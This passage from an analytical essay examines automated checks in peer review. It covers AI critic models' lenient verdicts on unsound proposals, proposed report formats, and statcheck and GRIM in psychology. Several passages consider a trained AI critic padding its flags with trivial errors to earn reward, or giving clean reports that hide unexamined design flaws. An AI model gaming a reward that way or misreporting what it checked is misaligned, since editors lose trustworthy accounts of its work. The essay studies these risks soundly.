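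| Model and prompt | Unsound proposals called sound | Sound proposals called sound |
|---|---|---|
| Average, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% |

These are positive judgements, and with the standard prompt most of the judgements of unsound designs were wrong. If 30% of proposals are unsound, then by Bayes' rule a "sound" verdict at the average rates with the standard prompt lowers the probability that a proposal is unsound only to 26%. That is barely better than the 28% left by an empty list in the earlier example, although the word "sound" is far more reassuring. With the strict prompt, Opus 4.6's "sound" verdict lowers the probability to about 15%, but the model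 also rejects a third of the sound proposals.

The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers saw the results and may have marked some papers down for them. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Measured against the researchers' judgments, the models with the standard prompt still called 64.8% of the unsound proposals sound, so flaws in the reviewers' labels explain only part of the problem.

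These findings suggest that a critic might call the invented trial sound even before it is trained with a reward for checkable flaws. They don't show that such a reward causes these verdicts. How leniently a critic judges before that training also depends on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared twelve models with human conference reviewers and found that the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families rated papers too high, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rated them too low.

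### Integrity and scientific quality

Hullman distinguishes two uses of automated checks, which helps explain what a critic's clean report is good for. Integrity filtering tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example whether its code and data reproduce the reported numbers and its citations exist. A good paper has to pass these checks, but passing them doesn't make it good. Epistemic filtering uses detectable signs, such as statistical significance or a preregistered analysis, to judge how valuable or credible the science is.

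Hullman reviewed 23 papers that link signs an AI could detect to research quality, and argues that this literature often shows that a model can detect a sign, then treats the sign as a measure of quality.

Even successful replication is weaker evidence than it seems. Hullman points out that a false result can replicate reliably when the cause of the error remains. For example, a model may beat its rivals every time because test data leaked into its training. Similarly, if researchers repeated the pneumonia trial at the same two hospitals, the drug might well appear to save lives again.

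Necessary checks are still worth running, and Hullman agrees where integrity is concerned. A script that catches swapped digits in a death count is useful and takes little effort to run. The disagreement is about what an editor may do when a paper passes. An editor who returns papers that fail and sends the rest to expert reviewers loses nothing by running the checks. But if papers that pass skip expert review, nobody will ask about the hospitals.

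Keeping a human in charge doesn't fully solve this. Hullman cites studies of AI-assisted decisions in which people relied too heavily on the information a system showed them, especially when they had little time or expertise to verify it. Some reviewers would probably also look less closely at a paper's design after seeing a clean report. But relying on a flag is different from relaxing because there isn't one, so the effect of a clean report needs its own test. Researchers could give reviewers the same flawed paper with either an empty report or no report, and compare how many in each group find the flaw.

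### What a report could state instead

Hullman asks people who build review tools to specify what a signal is supposed to show, how editors should use it, when it fails and how reviewers might misread it. A critic's report on each paper could include much of this. The next table is an invented report on the corrected trial.

| Kind of flaw | What the critic did | Result | Planted flaws found in tests |
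|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals and percentages | Recalculated all 34 | No errors found | 90 of 100 |
| Misquoted sources | Read 18 of the 25 cited papers | No errors found | 40 of 50 |
| Differences between groups other than the drug | Read the methods section | No flag | 3 of 30 |
| Unreported measures or exclusions | Did not check | No result | Not tested |

An editor can see from this that the numbers are probably right and that the comparison between the groups is still open. A single line reading "no issues found" would hide that difference. The report should also give false-flag rates, because the editor needs them to interpret any flags.

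Even a rough estimate of the detection rate for design flaws can be useful. Catching 3 of 30 planted flaws is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. But if 30% of papers have such a flaw and the false-flag rate is 2%, the probability that an unflagged paper has one is between 24% and 30% across that range, so the editor should reach the same conclusion whichever rate is correct.

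Bias is harder to deal with, since planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. If the critic finds 40% of planted design flaws but only 10% of real ones, the editor will estimate a 21% chance of a flaw when the correct figure is 28%. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the critic or changing its prompt, since either could alter the rates.

For design flaws, a report could also list the facts behind them without judging whether they matter. The list would have to be short and the same for every trial, or it too would bury the editor in detail. It might cover where the researchers recruited each group, how they assigned patients to treatment, who knew which patients got the drug and how many patients dropped out. If the paper omits one of these facts, the critic would write "not stated", which would expose some of the omissions that Litvak's systems missed.

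## What automatic statistics checks did in psychology

For about a decade, psychologists have had Statcheck, a free program that recalculates the statistical results in a paper. It can find only checkable errors and can't assess a study's design. Unlike a model in training, it doesn't learn from how people respond to its flags, so it will raise the same ones on the same paper until a programmer changes the code. Its record can therefore show what a critic limited to checkable errors finds and how authors and editors react, but not how a reward would change a critic.

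### Recalculating a p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The p-value can be calculated from two other numbers that papers normally print: the test statistic, which measures an effect against the noise in the data, and the degrees of freedom, which depend mostly on the sample size. If the three numbers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong.

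Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how statcheck looks for such mismatches:

1. It converts the paper to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", where 28 is the degrees of freedom.
3. It recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers.
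4. It compares this with the printed p-value, allowing for rounding, and flags a mismatch as an inconsistency.

In this example, a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which contradicts the printed claim. But the unrounded t could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, so the true p-value could be anywhere from .0498 to .0613. Part of that range is below .05, so statcheck doesn't flag the result. If the paper had printed 2.00, the range would shrink to about .055 to .056, and statcheck would flag the result as a decision inconsistency, meaning that the printed and recalculated p-values fall on opposite sides of .05.

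### Impossible averages

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced an even simpler check. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports an average of 5.19. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be a whole number too. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers can produce 5.19.

The same reasoning works for percentages. If the invented pneumonia trial reported that 12.5% of its 100 treated patients had died, the percentage would have to be wrong, because the number of deaths must be a whole number.

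The GRIM test stops working at 100 participants when averages are printed to two decimal places, because every two-digit ending is then possible. It also requires whole-number data and the right sample size. Brown and Heathers themselves wrongly flagged some averages because they mistook a scale of several questions for a single question. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) collects similar misuses from public debates about papers.

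### How many of the errors matter

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. The program could read results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency, but only 12.9% contained a decision inconsistency.

Individual p-values show a similar gap. Of the 24,961 p-values Statcheck flagged, 3,581 (14%) were decision inconsistencies. A critic given one point per mismatch would therefore get about 86% of its reward from errors that don't affect whether a result is significant. This is close to the four fifths estimated earlier for the GPT-5 checker of AI papers, although the two studies define a serious error differently.

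Some of statcheck's flags are correct but trivial. Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with an earlier manual check of 49 articles, where it raised 56 flags. Eleven of them were for reporting "p = .000", which is an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero. In *statcheck* (LSE Impact Blog, 2018), Nuijten described most inconsistencies as small and probably the result of innocent copy-paste mistakes.

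A decision inconsistency isn't necessarily serious either. Statcheck can't distinguish a test of the paper's main hypothesis from a test of whether participants understood the instructions, and the printed p-value may be a typo that the authors never relied on. Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found almost the same rates in linguistics, where 49% of articles had an inconsistency and 12% a decision inconsistency. To see whether such errors affected conclusions, they read the text around 164 decision inconsistencies and could interpret 155. In 132 of these (85%), the stated conclusion matched the wrong p-value. So most of these errors affected a claim in the paper, though not necessarily a main one.

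The number of flags is also a poor guide to how careless a paper is. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest error rates per p-value. Its articles reported 23 results on average, so statcheck had more to flag.

Brown and Heathers had the same problem when they rated severity. They could apply the GRIM test to 71 articles, and 36 appeared to contain an impossible average or percentage. They rated the problems as minor in 15 of these articles, moderate in 5 and substantial in 16. But the top rating mostly meant that an article had many inconsistencies, which can all come from one harmless error, such as a misprinted sample size.

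Brown and Heathers then requested the data behind the 21 moderate and substantial cases. They received data or enough detail to check nine articles, and all nine contained real reporting errors. In one, the errors had no substantive effect on the results. In another, the data also showed that the researchers had run some tests on the wrong averages, and Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting the paper. No script had flagged that analysis, but the impossible averages gave them a reason to look at the data. This supports the idea that searching for checkable errors can help people find other kinds.

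### Fifty thousand public reports

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, one of Nuijten's co-authors, ran statcheck on 50,845 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* reported that papers would get an entry whether or not statcheck had found a mistake.

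In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that authors had no warning, no way to verify the results and no chance to comment before they were published. A false flag could damage a researcher's reputation, and PubPeer entries were hard to remove. The society supported authors checking their own manuscripts, but it thought nobody should use statcheck in scientific articles or public postings until its rates of false flags and missed errors were clear.

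*Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) replied that statcheck's accuracy had already been measured against manual checks, and that no diagnostic tool is perfect. It also defended public discussion of errors, because the team's private letters to authors had never led to a documented correction. In a separate letter with the same title, Hartgerink (2016) acknowledged that the program had misread one kind of statistic in 151 of the papers, and was rescanning them all with a newer version. He added that authors received an email when a report appeared and could reply on the site. One researcher whose paper was flagged had called the report a "great service".

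The letters were about false flags rather than nitpicks. This fits the votes on OpenAIReview's comments, where people seemed to dislike false comments more often than trivial ones. Posting flags publicly probably widens the difference, because an author can ignore a correct remark about "p = .000" but has to defend the paper against a false claim of error.

Statcheck can raise at most one flag per printed result, so it can't inflate its list the way a trained critic might. In 2016, the number of papers with a report grew instead. Scanning another paper took almost no effort, but the authors still had to check each flag.

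### What passes the check

Researchers who run several tests are more likely to get a significant result by luck, and they often correct for this by raising their p-values. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, pointed out that statcheck doesn't recognize such corrections, a flaw that affects papers that pass the check as well as papers that fail it.

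Suppose two teams each run five tests, and each gets t(28) = 2.50 on one of them, which gives an uncorrected p-value of .019. The first team applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and reports p = .093. Statcheck recalculates .019 and flags a decision inconsistency. The second team skips the correction and reports p = .019, a significant result that may be luck, and statcheck flags nothing. If a trainer used statcheck to confirm a critic's flags, the critic would be rewarded for criticizing the more careful team.

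False flags of this sort are probably a small part of the total. Corrections caused eleven of the 56 flags in the comparison with the manual check, but Nuijten and colleagues found the word "Bonferroni" in only 96 of their 30,717 articles. That low number also raises the worry that many papers lack a correction they need, since the median article with readable results had eleven of them. Not every set of tests needs a correction, and there are methods other than Bonferroni's, but statcheck would pass a paper that lacked a needed correction as long as its numbers matched.

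An empty report can also mean that statcheck found little it could check. It usually can't read tables, and it misses results with extra figures between the test statistic and the p-value. In the manual comparison, it read 67.5% of the results. Nearly half of the 30,717 articles contained nothing it could read. In Hullman's terms, even a complete check would cover only a paper's integrity, not its scientific quality.

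### After journals adopted statcheck

Some publishers and journals now run statcheck before publication, when authors can still correct mistakes quietly. The psychology publisher PsychOpen has run it on all accepted articles since 2017. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, compared two journals that made it part of peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, each with a similar journal that hadn't. They used more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Both inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that adopted statcheck.

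The comparison journals make it unlikely that a general improvement in psychology explains the whole decline. But journals chose whether to use statcheck, and editors who adopt it may be making other changes to improve statistics at the same time. *Psychological Science*, for example, recruited six statistical advisers in 2016, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strengthening Psychological Science with Specialized Statistical Review*. With only two adopting journals, a few policies like this could account for part of the difference. Nuijten and Wicherts call their findings preliminary support for statcheck. A stronger test would randomly assign manuscripts at the same journal to receive a statcheck report or not.

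I think statcheck probably did cause much of the decline, because it flags results for authors to fix. But the study also used statcheck to measure the outcome, and statcheck can pass numbers that are consistent but wrong. Suppose the true result is t(28) = 2.10, p = .045, and an author mistypes the t as 2.00. Changing the p-value to .055 would pass statcheck and leave both numbers wrong. An author who checked the original output would correct the t instead.

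### Whether attention to design fell

We found no study of whether reviewers or authors paid less attention to design after a journal adopted statcheck. The closest evidence comes from *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* (Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues, 2022), which wasn't about statcheck. The study covered 1,319 papers from *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, one of Nuijten and Wicherts' comparison journals. The table shows the percentage of papers that reported each of three practices related to design.

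| Practice | *Psychological Science*, 2016 | 2020 | Comparison journal, 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the sample size | 64 | 92 | 50 | 81 |
| Rule for stopping or excluding data | 89 | 83 | 67 | 79 |
| Preregistered plan | 3 | 45 | 3 | 20 |

*Psychological Science* gained about as much as the other journal on sample sizes and far more on preregistration, which we would not expect if statcheck had drawn attention away from design in general. It lost ground on stopping and exclusion rules, but most of that drop came in 2017 and the figure later partly recovered.

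This is weak evidence, because *Psychological Science* also had its own guidelines on these practices and awarded badges for preregistration, which could have hidden a harmful effect of statcheck. A reader can also tick these practices off a list. A team could preregister the pneumonia trial, justify its 200 patients and still recruit the two groups at different hospitals. A more direct test would have experts count the objections to study design in referee reports from before and after statcheck's adoption, without knowing which were which.

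There is also less reason to expect checks for small errors to displace deeper criticism with statcheck than with a trained AI critic. Statcheck runs separately in a few seconds, so it takes almost none of the reviewer's time, whereas a language model has to divide its reasoning between checking arithmetic and looking for more substantive problems.

### Whether papers that pass replicate more often

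We also found no study that compared how often papers with and without statcheck flags replicate, though there are reasons to expect some connection. Nuijten and colleagues cite earlier work in which papers with more reporting errors tended to come from authors who didn't share their data. They also cite a survey in which psychologists who admitted to rounding p-values down also tended to admit to questionable practices that are more common, such as leaving out measures that hadn't worked.

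The difference in replication rates between papers with and without a flag could easily be too small for existing replication projects to detect. Suppose 45% of papers without a flag replicate and 35% of papers with one do. If half of all papers have a flag, researchers would need about 750 replications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

What a clean statcheck result indicates may also depend on when the paper came out. Before a journal adopts statcheck, a clean result might be a sign of careful authors. Once every author has to fix whatever it flags before publication, careless teams pass too, so a clean result no longer helps an editor identify the careful ones.
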